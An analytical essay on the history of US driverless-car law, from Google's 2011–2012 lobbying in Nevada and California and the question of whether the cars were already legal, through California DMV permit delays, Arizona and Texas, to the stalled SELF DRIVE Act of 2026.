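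In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no worse than that of human drivers, which they took to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If cars cause *r* deaths per mile, the probability of no deaths in *n* miles is about *e* to the power −*rn*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 divided by *r*. Waymo's total came close to 275 million miles only in 2026. Injury crashes are far more common, so the evidence on those arrived sooner, but not by 2017.

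RAND also published the best-known estimate of how many lives would be lost by waiting. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared letting automated vehicles onto the market when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison under hundreds of assumptions about how quickly people would buy the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Over thirty years, allowing the cars earlier almost always saved more lives, and in some runs it saved over half a million more.

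The model shows why it can be a mistake to insist on near perfection. But Kalra and Groves were asking what to do with a car already 10% safer than human drivers, and in 2017 no company could show that it had one. In their permissive scenario, such cars went on sale in 2020. No manufacturer was selling one to the public that year, so the model failed as a forecast, but its argument still holds for a car that has already proved somewhat safer.

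Deploying early can also end a company's learning if it loses its permit and its investors after a crash. McGillis cited a study by Cruise and two university institutes, which found that Cruise's cars had 53% fewer collisions than human-driven ride-hailing cars in San Francisco, though he said others would have to corroborate the companies' figures. Three months later, a Cruise car injured a pedestrian whom a human driver had just struck. California suspended the company's permit, and General Motors eventually gave up on the robotaxi business.

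### Would certainty have brought more money?

Supporters of the bills have a good reply to the arithmetic, which is that Waymo drove its 270 million miles without a federal framework. With one, investors might have put in more money sooner, the cars might have improved faster, and the fleet of 2024 might have been many times larger. In a 2021 McKinsey survey of executives working on automated driving, which McGillis reports, 52% of those in North America named regulation as the main bottleneck, while 29% named technology.

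Executives stand to gain from that answer, but they also know their business. Their complaint about the exemption limit is the most believable. A company allowed to make so few vehicles cannot spread the cost of a production line over enough of them, so it will hesitate to design a vehicle without manual controls.

It is harder to show that the industry as a whole lacked money. In 2018, the year the bills failed, SoftBank announced it would invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, and Honda committed another $2.75 billion over several years. Heritage counts about 400 companies in the field in North America, more than 150 of which have raised a first large round of venture capital.

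Trucking in Texas comes closer to testing whether regulation was the obstacle. The state's 2017 law allowed driverless vehicles without special registration or extra insurance and treated the driving system as a licensed operator, so companies there had about as much legal certainty as a state can give. Six years later, the trucks hauling freight between Dallas and Houston still carried safety drivers. In one five-day demonstration run between Dallas and Atlanta, the people on board had to take the wheel several times. McGillis himself attributes the industry's troubles that year to rising interest rates, internal quarrels and the cost of both the technology and a driver. Aurora, one of the leading firms, lost $1.7 billion in 2022.

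Germany provides a similar test at the national level. Loyola praises its 2021 statute as the first complete legal framework for Level 4 driving and urges American policymakers to study it. When he wrote, a shuttle project in Hamburg was preparing to take its first passengers, while Waymo was already selling rides in four American cities under the state rules he calls disjointed. Legal certainty probably would have helped makers of purpose-built vehicles, but on this evidence it does not produce a driverless service when the software is not ready.

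### The patchwork

The remaining complaint is that fifty sets of state rules slow everyone down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (January 2026) gives preventing a patchwork of state rules as one of its main reasons for supporting a new federal bill. Loyola says companies consistently report that federal inaction pushes states to write inconsistent rules.

Differences between states' rules do cost companies money. A company entering a new state has to learn another permit process, file different reports and buy different insurance. Daniel Mallinson, a political scientist at Penn State, and his colleagues find that differing rules raise firms' costs but also give them leverage and a choice of friendly states. Waymo's state policy manager used that leverage in 2022 when he told Reuters that other states had really great ports but not the regulatory environment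 of Texas. His point would have been clear to California legislators, whom the Teamsters were then pressing to require a person in every heavy automated truck.

The word "patchwork" covers two problems. If all fifty states allowed driverless cars but each had its own forms, the differences would be a nuisance. A law that requires a human on board is a barrier, because the company then pays for both the technology and a driver. A single national rule would end the nuisance, but it would remove the barrier only if it allowed cars to run without a human on board. If Congress had adopted the Teamsters' principles in 2018, the national rule would have required companies in Arizona to put drivers back in their cars.

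Some legal barriers remain. The District of Columbia allows only testing, and a bill to permit deployment stalled in a council committee in November 2026 while members and activists argued over lost jobs and public safety, according to Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*. The council knows that residents who want to ride in driverless taxis are waiting on the law, and it has chosen to delay.

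Differences between state rules matter more for vehicles that cross state lines. A robotaxi company has to map each city and set up depots there anyway, so one more permit adds little burden. But in 2023 Texas let a truck drive itself with nobody aboard, while California barred even the testing of automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds on public roads. A driverless truck bound from Dallas to Los Angeles would have had to stop at the California border. McGillis therefore thought states and cities could regulate ride-hailing but wanted a federal role for trucks, and proposed tying highway money to a state's willingness to permit tests, much as Congress did with the drinking age. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that states were still writing their own truck rules, amid public wariness and some litigation.

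### The bill's successor

Congress has also found it easier to agree on trucks. On May 22, 2026, the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a $580 billion transportation bill that includes the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles, according to a law firm's summary, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring makers to show, through a documented safety case, that a truck drives at least as safely as one with a human driver. The bill would also confirm that existing federal preemption on truck safety covers automated trucks.

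Organized labor won some provisions in that bill. Vehicles carrying hazardous cargo or mainly children would need a human operator on board. Remote drivers would need commercial qualifications and would have to work in the United States. Time spent monitoring a truck would count toward the legal limits on driving hours. The bill would also fund training for drivers and mechanics.

The bill for cars, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, has had more trouble getting through Congress. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's staff memo *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) summarizes a version that also relies on a safety case. A maker would have to present evidence on matters such as how the car responds to emergency vehicles and school buses, whether it obeys local traffic law, and how it resists hacking. The bill would let makers leave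 out manual controls, allow limited commercial testing, and put crash reporting into law. A separate draft from the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, proposed raising the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*.

Preemption remains the main dispute. The clause Sidley quotes protects the manufacture and sale of any vehicle with a safety case but does not mention operation, so courts would probably have to decide whether a state could let a company sell a robotaxi and still require a licensed person inside it. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about the bill's broad claim of federal authority, which the group considers unnecessary. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11, and that Debbie Dingell, the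 Michigan Democrat who had sponsored it with Bob Latta of Ohio, withdrew her name and voted against it. She said she still expected Congress to pass a bipartisan framework.

In June Peters and colleagues reported that the committee had no bipartisan agreement, though its leaders still hoped to attach the bill to the transportation package. Wilson (2026) reported in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, an article for the advocacy site Streetsblog USA, that talks on the package were then delayed over the summer. In *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026), she reported that by mid-November petitioners were urging Democrats to abandon the transportation bill. If Congress does not act before the session ends in early January 2027, the SELF DRIVE Act will lapse, as an earlier bill of the same name did in the Congress that first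 took it up, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

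## Were driverless cars illegal before states acted?

According to the Associated Press article *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (Pritchard, May 2014), Google's engineers decided around 2010 that their cars would soon be ready for the public, but such cars were "almost certainly illegal" in the United States. Google then persuaded Nevada and California to legalize them.

Bryant Walker Smith, a lawyer who was then a fellow at Stanford, had already come to a different answer. He read the main road traffic treaty, the federal vehicle standards and the vehicle codes of all fifty states, and found no law that categorically prohibited automated driving. He released the study as a working paper in 2012, and a law review published an updated version as Smith (2014), *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*. Pritchard's article quoted Smith on Google's influence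 over Nevada's rules, but not on whether the cars were legal.

If Pritchard was right, Google's more than 100,000 miles of test driving in California had been illegal, and the first state laws lifted a ban. If Smith was right, those laws put conditions on something companies could already do.

### Three layers of law

Smith started from the principle that people may do whatever no law prohibits, then looked for a law that prohibited driverless cars. Ryan Calo, a legal scholar at Stanford, had applied the same principle to these cars in April 2011, writing in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* that a car should be free to drive itself unless some law forbids it.

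The existing law most likely to have banned driverless cars was the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which set common rules for drivers in different countries. It requires every vehicle to have a driver who is "at all times ... able to control" it. The treaty has the same force in the United States as an act of Congress. If it banned self-driving cars, no state could have legalized them, and Nevada's law would not have helped Google.

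Smith thought the treaty probably did not ban them. The person in a research car can start it, stop it and take over at any point, which is probably enough control to comply. In his summary of the study for a Stanford website, Smith argued that a car with nobody behind the wheel would probably comply too if it drove at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human. He reasoned that such a car would be under control whether its legal driver was a person, a computer or a company.

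This second step is less certain than the first. The diplomats who wrote the 1949 treaty had human drivers in mind, including people in charge of horses or cattle, and Smith was predicting how officials would read the text. He expected the technology to affect how the treaty was interpreted more than the treaty affected the technology. The 1968 Vienna Convention has similar wording and had 81 parties by 2020, according to Smith's *New technologies and old treaties*, but it does not bind the United States.

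Smith found no general prohibition in the federal vehicle standards, and only one rule, on emergency flashers, that might be a problem. That finding fits the cars Google was testing, which were ordinary Toyotas and Audis with added sensors and software. It is less useful for a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google announced a small fleet of those in the same week that Pritchard's article appeared.

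State vehicle codes were the hardest laws to apply to driverless cars. They were written for a licensed human who can exercise judgment, and many require that person to drive in a "reasonable" or "prudent" way. Nobody knew how those words would apply to decisions that engineers had made months earlier. Rules on following distance might also stop trucks from driving close together in groups. The District of Columbia required drivers to give their full time and attention to driving, and kept that rule when its council passed a law on autonomous vehicles.

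The clearest obstacle was in New York, which required a driver to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel while the car was moving. This was basically the only such provision Smith found in any state, according to *Are Autonomous Cars Even Legal?*, a press excerpt posted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Smith pointed out that the rule does not require the driver to steer.

A police officer who saw someone driving with no hands could still call it reckless and write a ticket, Smith said in 2015 in an article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Hands-Free Cars Take Wheel, and Law Isn’t Stopping Them*.

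Staff of two California legislative committees analyzed a bill on self-driving cars in 2012, and their analyses support Smith's reading. In *Bill Analysis*, for the Senate committee, Cornwell (2012) wrote that the state's vehicle code did not require a person to drive a vehicle, and that this omission had not mattered as long as self-driving cars were futuristic. The Assembly committee's analyst reported the same.

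Pritchard's phrase was therefore too strong for the cars on the road in 2011, which had people at the wheel. He cited no statute that they broke. According to *Google robocar breakthrough*, a blog post about the company's 2010 announcement of the project, most people who had looked at the question thought the tests were legal with a human ready to take over and a second person watching a screen. The law was uncertain for a car with nobody in it. It was hard to be more certain than Smith's "probably", because no company was yet running such a car and no court had a case to decide.

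### Regulation mistaken for legalization

By early 2013 Nevada, Florida and California had passed laws on automated vehicles. Smith concluded from his finding that these laws had mainly regulated the vehicles, though news reports commonly said the laws had legalized them. Nevada required both the vehicle and its operator to register specially with the state. Neighboring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, had no such requirement.

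He still thought the laws were useful. They set basic safety requirements, started a public discussion and signaled that the state welcomed the technology. They also reduced uncertainty for companies, which value "definitely legal" more than "probably legal."

Legislators seem to have been unsure whether they were legalizing driverless cars or regulating something already legal. Nevada's act describes itself as "authorizing" the operation of autonomous vehicles in the state (Nevada Legislature, *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*), which suggests its drafters believed they were giving permission. California's bill, as it stood in June 2012, would neither limit nor expand "the existing authority" to operate such vehicles until 120 days after the state had adopted its rules, so its drafters evidently thought some authority already existed.

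### How Google got a law in Nevada

In January 2011, David Goldwater, a former Nevada legislator turned lobbyist, talked with Anthony Levandowski, one of the leaders of Google's self-driving car project, at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. They discussed the legal obstacles, and Google hired Goldwater after he suggested that it avoid California's difficult politics and begin in Nevada, where the legislature preferred light regulation.

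Three months later, Goldwater presented Assembly Bill 511 to a committee that had already discussed mopeds and rides for the elderly that afternoon. Earlier in the hearing, he had spoken for two Las Vegas taxi companies against exempting a nonprofit ride service from the state's certificate requirement. Besides its sections on driverless cars, the bill included a parking program for electric cars, which a lobbyist for General Motors presented.

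Goldwater asked the committee to imagine a state that could "get the law in front of this kind of technology," and he returned to the idea several times, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011). He said Google wanted the motor vehicle department to write rules for a special endorsement on a driver's license, and was not seeking grants or tax breaks. He added that Nevada might attract engineering and manufacturing as a result.

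One assemblyman asked whether Google would commit to developing the cars in Nevada, and Goldwater replied that it was hard to commit to being anywhere in a global economy. Another asked how many years off the cars were. Goldwater called that an argument "billionaires have with engineers" and gave no date. A third asked whether he could send his children to their grandmother's house alone. Nobody spoke against the bill or asked whether the tests were illegal at the time, and Goldwater did not say they were.

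Calo welcomed the Nevada legislation but found it poorly drafted. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle was circular, and he thought it might cover a Lexus that could park itself. Stanford CIS's *Google Lobbies Nevada To Allow Driverless Cars* cites a New York Times report from May that Google was "quietly lobbying" for two bills in Nevada, one of which would let the person behind the wheel send text messages. The texting bill is the best evidence that some existing law stood in Google's way, because a ban on texting applied to whoever sat in the driver's seat, and a self-driving car is worth much less to a buyer who still has to watch the road.

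Nevada's Assembly Bill 511 passed in June. *Nevada authorizes driverless cars (like the ones at Google)* (Hsu, 2011) reports that Google's cars had driven more than 140,000 miles in California by then. Pritchard writes that the bill moved too fast for likely opponents, mainly carmakers, to influence it, and that test rides won over the governor and other officials. The timing of the governor's support is less clear, because the Las Vegas Review-Journal described Governor Brian Sandoval taking a ten-mile trip in a Google Prius in July, after the bill had passed. That ride could have helped Google only with the rules that followed.

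Google had the most influence over the rules. Bruce Breslow, who ran the motor vehicle department, had been fascinated by driverless cars since he saw an exhibit at the 1964 World's Fair. He set aside other projects and moved money around to avoid having to ask for the $200,000 the work required. His staff had only a few months to write rules for a technology they did not know. David Estrada, the legal director of Google's research division, traveled to Carson City for their meetings, and Breslow credited him with suggestions that made the rules much shorter and less burdensome. Smith attended one session where Google, not the department, responded to carmakers' suggestions. "It wasn't always clear who was leading," he said.

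Nevada was open for testing self-driving cars by the end of 2011. In May 2012, state officials tested a Google car on public roads and gave it a passing grade. As of 2014, this was the only time a government body had tested one of the company's cars on open roads, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*.

### California and the empty car

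Google then repeated the campaign in California. In January 2012 the company met with Alex Padilla, a state senator with an engineering degree from MIT, and in March he rode in one of its cars to the news conference where he announced his bill, SB 1298. Padilla said Nevada's law helped him persuade colleagues, because none of them wanted a famous California company to move jobs to another state.

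The legislature changed its mind several times in six months about cars with nobody in them.

| Version | What it meant for a car with nobody in it |
|---|---|
| Existing law | Nothing required a person to drive |
| April draft | Allowed, once the maker certified that the car had certain safety features |
| June draft | Barred until the car met federal requirements or the state set standards, with the bar to expire on January 1, 2017 |
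| Committee analyst's proposal | No route at all until a future legislature created one |

The analyst, Howard Posner, worked for the Assembly's transportation committee. He thought the legislature should wait for extensive road experience with drivers at the wheel before it authorized cars without them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2012), a later legislature would "almost certainly" want to allow driverless cars once people were sure they were safe, but nobody could be sure yet. Posner also objected to the requirements for selling the cars to the public. The manufacturer only had to certify, among other things, that it had tested the technology on public roads, which in his view gave no assurance that it worked. He wanted an independent body to judge the results.

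Google's representative, Jon Ross, told the committee that removing the bill's route to driverless cars would send the wrong message. He warned that companies would take it as a request to develop the cars in another state, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Says California Legislators Could Drive Away Robotic Cars*. Posner recalled hearing that Padilla would not accept the change, and took this to mean that Google would not. Padilla said his own office had made the decisions. The drafts partly support Padilla, because between April and June the bill became much stricter than the version Google had first backed.

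Posner was right about the technology. Smith, who is often quoted as saying the cars were legal, agreed that nobody had shown they were safe on their own. He calculated in 2012 that Google's cars would have to drive themselves more than 725,000 miles without a crash before anyone could say, with 99% confidence, that they crashed less often than ordinary cars. For fatal crashes, the figure was 300 million miles. To his knowledge, Google had reached neither, according to Stanford CIS's *Driverless Cars OK'd for California Roads*. When a reporter said on the radio in 2013 that the technology had arrived, Smith replied that nobody had shown that the research cars could drive unsupervised at a reasonable level of risk, he recounted on the robotics site Robohub.

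Posner's amendment would have required a company with a safe driverless car to win another vote in Sacramento before using it, even though the bill already left the decision on empty cars to officials who could wait for evidence. His objection to the expiry date in the June draft was stronger. The bar would have lapsed in 2017 even if nobody had written a standard, so empty cars would have been allowed regardless of how they had performed.

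Most of the fighting over the bill was about liability. Carmakers feared that people would sue them when equipment that Google had added to their cars failed. The Assembly committee advanced the bill on the condition that work on the liability language continue, IT World Canada reported, but Pritchard writes that trial lawyers successfully lobbied to keep the carmakers liable. The Senate approved the final version 33 to 0 on August 29, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on September 25, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012).

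Brown held the ceremony at Google's headquarters. When asked who would get the ticket if a driverless car ran a red light, he said, "I don't know—whoever owns the car, I would think," according to a press report quoted in *Notes on Autonomous Cars*. Cornwell had raised the same question in April.

Driverless cars were still possible, but they now needed approval from the state's motor vehicle department, which did not finish its rules for them until 2018. The old code had probably not forbidden such cars, so to that extent Google had lobbied for a restriction on itself.

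### Why ask for rules?

Pritchard's explanation is that Google feared that if lawmakers first considered driverless cars after a bad crash, they might set the technology back by years. By approaching them earlier, with test rides and talk of jobs, the company could hope for a friendlier law.

Supporters of the California bill gave a second reason, telling the Senate committee that investors needed to be confident the finished product would be legal to drive. This is plausible for a company with a product to sell, but it explains little about testing, which Google had done for years without a statute. Official approval also made the cars look respectable. Nevada issued Google its first testing license, and a governor was photographed in the car.

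Companies also ask for rules because they want to write them, and a rule that looks like a safety measure can keep competitors out. The April draft of the California bill, for example, would have let a company test on public roads only if it had already completed 10,000 miles of road tests. Google had driven many times that distance, but Cornwell warned that a newcomer would have no legal way to drive those miles in California. The requirement was gone by June. It isn't clear who had added it, so it does not prove that Google set out to block its rivals.

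Google seems most likely to have wanted a law because it feared a backlash and wanted certainty about a future product, since those motives would explain why it was willing to accept duties that Arizona did not impose. The evidence is thin, however. Pritchard quotes no Google executive on why the company wanted a law, and Chris Urmson, who led the project, said only that few people understood the technology deeply and that it was important to inform policymakers. AI companies have since asked for regulation of their own products, and people have raised the same doubts about their motives.

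### The change by 2015

Within a few years Smith's view had become the usual one. He told a reporter in May 2015 that most states did not expressly prohibit automated vehicles, and the headline was that the law was not stopping them. Regulators were also losing interest in special statutes. In an article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*, Smith called the idea that the cars were probably legal "the default assumption." He thought that rules became more onerous once a state wrote a specific framework, and that they were probably aimed at the wrong things. He believed that experience of such frameworks had helped persuade people that they did not need the legislation.

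Legislators kept trying in 2016, introducing bills on autonomous vehicles in at least 14 states, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *As driverless cars hit the streets states weigh new rules* (2016). By that April, eight states and the District of Columbia had addressed the subject. In the other states, companies could test the vehicles on public streets because no law covered such tests.

In 2012 Smith had found almost nothing in federal law that applied to driverless cars, but the federal question became harder once Google wanted to leave out the steering wheel. Urmson petitioned NHTSA in November 2015, and in February 2016 the agency told him it could treat the car's AI system as the driver under federal law, Fortune (2016) reported. Google hoped to have the cars on the market by 2020. But NHTSA's chief counsel wrote that the company still had to work out whether and how it could certify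 that the system met a standard written for cars with human drivers.

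## What happened once the law allowed driverless cars

From April 2, 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could license cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Occupational Health & Safety's *Driverless Vehicle Testing, Use OK in California* (2018) reported that some 50 companies already had permission to test in the state with a safety driver. Streetsblog California's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light-Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019) reported that by December 2019, 65 companies had permits to test with a safety driver, and Waymo was still the only one with a permit to test without one. If the law had been holding back the companies already testing in 2018, many of them should have applied for driverless permits at once.

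People who think the technology held driverless cars back start from numbers like these. They argue that the software was not good enough and that looser regulation would have changed little. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed work in ten fields and called the technology's unreadiness apparent, but found no agreement on its causes. It traced the main failures to how the software interprets a scene and decides what to do, and also listed licensing, liability and public distrust as obstacles. The review covers cars that people would own. Robotaxis have come much further, and they have enough dated permits to check the claim that the technology was what held them back.

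### Why California's rules came three years late

The 2012 law that Google had lobbied for required the DMV to adopt its rules "no later than January 1, 2015" (California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012)). Rules for testing with a safety driver took effect in September 2014. Rules for cars without one took effect 39 months after the deadline.

An Associated Press story in December 2014 called California's situation "a rare case of the law getting ahead of an emerging technology" (R&D World's *California puzzles over safety of driverless cars* (2014)). The DMV had to decide when a driverless car was safe enough for the public, but there was no accepted way to measure that. The department could let companies certify their own cars, as federal law does, or have independent testers check them, as in Europe. In July 2014 it asked testing firms whether they could do the job. Two in Europe and two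 in Ohio replied, but none was ready to start. The department missed the deadline, citing safety concerns, and called a public workshop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV delays rules for driverless cars as it seeks more input* (2014).

A year later Google was pressing the state far harder than any other company was, according to CBS News' *Google antsy as California slow on self-driving car rules*. Asked when the technology would be mainstream, Sarah Hunter, a policy director at Google's experimental lab, joked, "Whenever the DMV pass their operational regulations." State officials wanted Google to prove that its cars drove as safely as people, and they asked the whole industry for safety data, which its competitors did not want to share. At the time, NHTSA held that any state authorizing self-driving cars should require a licensed driver who could take control. California's transportation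 secretary, Brian Kelly, took that as a "go-slow message from the federal government."

The DMV published its first draft rules on December 16, 2015. They would have required a licensed operator in every car, which ruled out Google's prototype without a steering wheel. An outside organization would have had to test each model, and makers could have leased the cars but not sold them. *Google Is 'Disappointed' With California's New Self-Driving Cars Rules* (Korosec, 2015) reported that Google said it was "gravely disappointed." Brad Templeton, a writer who had consulted for Google's car project, warned in *California DMV regulations may kill the state's robocar lead* (4brad, 2015) that the state would become "just another contender."

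The department revised the draft in 2016 and formally proposed rules for cars without drivers in March 2017. After three rounds of comments, the state's Office of Administrative Law approved the testing rules on February 26, 2018, according to the California DMV. The final version let a company certify that it had tested its car and was satisfied the car was safe, as manufacturers had wanted in 2014. The DMV's question about safety was fair, and engineers could not answer it either. But the department's long search for an independent test failed, and the critics have a point that it could have accepted self-certification years earlier.

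Legislators in Sacramento fought over the empty car in 2012 and handed the question to the DMV. This contradicts the Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* (2017), which states that policymakers "did not even consider that a human might not be driving."

### Who used the new permits

Waymo received California's first driverless testing permit in October 2018. Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles, followed in April 2020. In July 2020 AutoX got permission to run one car around its San Jose headquarters (California DMV, 2020). Zoox became the fourth that September (Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Issues Zoox Permit to Test Driverless Cars without Humans* (2020)), and Cruise became the fifth in October, with five cars (Transport Topics). Two and a half years after the rules took effect, five of about 60 companies had received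 driverless permits.

The paperwork was probably too light to explain this. An applicant had to carry $5 million of insurance, which the state already required for tests with a safety driver. It also had to train remote operators, notify local governments and write a plan for dealing with the police. The hard part was certifying that the car could operate without a driver. Cruise had planned to start driverless tests at the end of 2019 but chose to postpone them to work longer on its safety technology, according to Automotive Fleet.

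A company that wants to charge passengers in California needs a deployment permit from the DMV and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The DMV issued its first deployment permit to Nuro in 2020, for deliveries. On September 30, 2021, it gave one each to Cruise and Waymo. Cruise could run without drivers at night in parts of San Francisco, while Waymo's permit was for cars with safety drivers, Insurance Journal (2021) reported. In June 2022 the CPUC let Cruise charge for driverless rides, the first such approval in the state (Liedtke 2022, *GM's Cruise can now charge for robotaxi rides in San Francisco*). Cruise could use only 30 cars, at no more than 30 miles an hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and not in heavy rain or fog, according to the CPUC. The CPUC let Waymo charge for driverless rides in August 2023.

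In the fall of 2026 the California DMV listed 26 companies with permits to test with a safety driver, six that could test without one and four with deployment permits. One of the four, Mercedes-Benz, has a Level 3 freeway system that works only up to 40 miles an hour. Another, Zoox, was still listed in the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* in August only for a driverless pilot, which does not allow fares. The number of companies testing with safety drivers has fallen by about half since the driverless rules took effect. Most of those that left had never obtained a driverless permit.

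### Arizona and Texas

California's permits might have discouraged companies that were ready. If so, those companies should have shown up in states that required less.

Arizona placed few requirements on self-driving car tests. In December 2016, Uber moved its test cars there from San Francisco after refusing to apply for a California permit. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) welcomed the company and said it needed no special permits or licensing. The governor's 2015 executive order did require a licensed employee or contractor to monitor and operate each vehicle, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*.

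On October 19, 2017, Waymo started running minivans in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler with an employee in the back seat and nobody at the wheel (Krisher, 2017, *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers*). In March 2018, the governor issued an order setting terms for cars with nobody in them. It required operators to send the state a written statement that the vehicle met the requirements (U.S. Department of Energy). Arizona's express permission came about five months after Waymo's first tests and only weeks before California's. The late rule did not delay Waymo, because Arizona's officials had not treated the lack of one as a ban.

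By early 2018, Waymo had everything it needed from the state, including a permit to run a ride-hailing service (Smart Cities Dive). It opened a paid service that December, mostly with safety drivers. From the summer of 2019, a few hundred "early riders" who had signed nondisclosure agreements could ride without a safety driver, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. In 2020, only 5–10% of rides were driverless until October 8, when Waymo opened the driverless service to the public (Waymo 2020). This was almost three years after the first tests, though no Arizona rule had made Waymo wait, and no competitor opened a driverless taxi service there sooner.

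Texas had no law against driverless cars when Google began testing in Austin in 2015. In October of that year Steve Mahan, a blind man who had directed a center for the blind in California, rode alone through the city in Google's prototype, which had a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Two months later California proposed to bar that vehicle from its roads. Mahan's ride is the best evidence that Google was ready long before California's rules were, but one trip by a slow car on roads that Google had surveyed in great detail does not show that the company could run a taxi service. Google did not open one in Austin, where state law would have allowed it, and its next cars had test drivers at the wheel until October 2017.

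A Texas law that took effect in September 2017 made clear that driverless cars were legal in the state. Some manufacturers had told officials they were wary of testing in a state whose statutes did not mention the technology, according to Roads & Bridges' *New law allows driverless vehicles on Texas roads* (2017). Supporters said the bill would give companies regulatory certainty (Texas House Research Organization). Cruise completed its first paid public rides in Austin more than five years later, in December 2022. By then it was already charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, and its chief executive said that experience would speed up the launches in new cities (Hope (2022), in *Cruise Launches in Phoenix and Austin*). Cruise had started in California, which had the most rules of any state, but was also where its engineers worked and where it faced its most difficult streets.

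### How much time California cost

The delay was shorter than 39 months, because for most of that time no company was ready to run a car without a safety driver. A better estimate counts the months from each company's first sign of readiness until California let it go ahead.

| Company and step | Sign that it was ready | When California allowed it | Longest plausible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, testing without a safety driver | Did so in Arizona in October 2017 | October 2018 | 12 months |
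| Nuro, deliveries with nobody on board | Did so in Arizona in December 2018 | April 2020 | 16 months |
| Cruise, testing without a safety driver | Planned it for late 2019, then postponed it | October 2020 | Probably none |
| Cruise, charging for driverless rides | Had the DMV's permit in September 2021 | June 2022 | 8 months |
| Waymo, charging for driverless rides | Applied to the CPUC in December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |

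The missing rules caused less than half of Waymo's first 12 months of waiting. The rest passed between April 2018, when Waymo could apply for a permit, and the day it got one. Nuro has the clearest complaint, because the 2018 rules left out commercial vehicles and the DMV did not add light delivery vans until December 2019. The later wait for permission to charge fares delayed Cruise and Waymo at least as long as the missed deadline did, though the deadline got more press coverage.

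The delays affected three companies and people who would have liked a ride. They are unlikely to have caused any deaths. Korosec (2017), in *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, put the Chandler fleet at about 100 minivans. If California had let Waymo run 100 more for that year, each covering 50,000 miles, they would have driven 5 million miles, and human drivers cause about 0.06 deaths over that distance. The lost revenue was also small. If each of Cruise's 30 cars had carried two $15 fares an hour, eight hours a night, between its DMV and CPUC approvals, Cruise would have taken in about $1.8 million, compared with its loss of about $1.9 billion in 2022.

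Google had hoped to put its prototype in public hands as early as 2016. After the DMV's hostile draft, it gave up on that car and fitted its software to ordinary minivans. Google might object that this change of design was the larger loss, but the prototype could not handle fog or snow, and the federal vehicle standards would have limited it in every state.

Tesla runs a limited robotaxi service in Austin, while its "robotaxis" in the San Francisco Bay Area have human drivers who use driver-assistance software, according to CBT News. California has more rules than Texas, but Tesla has held a California testing permit for years and has reported no autonomous test miles there for six years in a row (Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*), so it has not begun the steps that could lead to a driverless permit.

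### Forecasts and outcomes

Companies and commentators were far more confident than this record would justify.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Google, 2014: people outside its small team of experts might use its cars as early as 2016 | A few hundred early riders near Phoenix could travel without a safety driver from 2019 |
| Chris Urmson of Google, 2015: he did not want his son to need a license at 16, about three and a half years later | In 2019 nearly every 16-year-old who wanted to get around by car still needed one |
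| Google, 2015: commercial use by 2020 for its car without a steering wheel | Waymo opened to the public in October 2020 with minivans that had steering wheels |
| Ford, 2016: a robotaxi without steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | None entered service |
| Waymo, 2017: a driverless service that would eventually cover much of Phoenix's 600 square miles | In 2020 its area was somewhat larger than San Francisco, which covers about 47 |
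| Elon Musk, 2019: Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | A limited service in Austin in 2025 |
| Kyle Vogt of Cruise, December 2022: "the golden years of AV expansion" | California suspended Cruise's permits ten months later |

Michigan Public's *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year* (2023) quotes Vogt's phrase and describes what happened afterward. Google's date of 2020 came closest to being met, though with a different car and only in a few suburbs.

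In February 2016, the energy and transport consultants Tillemann and McCormick (2016) argued in *This Could Be The Biggest Hurdle For Driverless Cars* that the industry was making remarkable progress on cost, technology and consumer acceptance, which left policy as "the last major hurdle." They concluded that "without Washington, autonomous vehicles will go nowhere fast." Congress went on to pass no law on driverless cars and NHTSA issued no performance standard for them, yet driverless taxis now run in ten metropolitan areas. They were right that a developer's misstep could set off a public backlash, as happened to Uber and Cruise.

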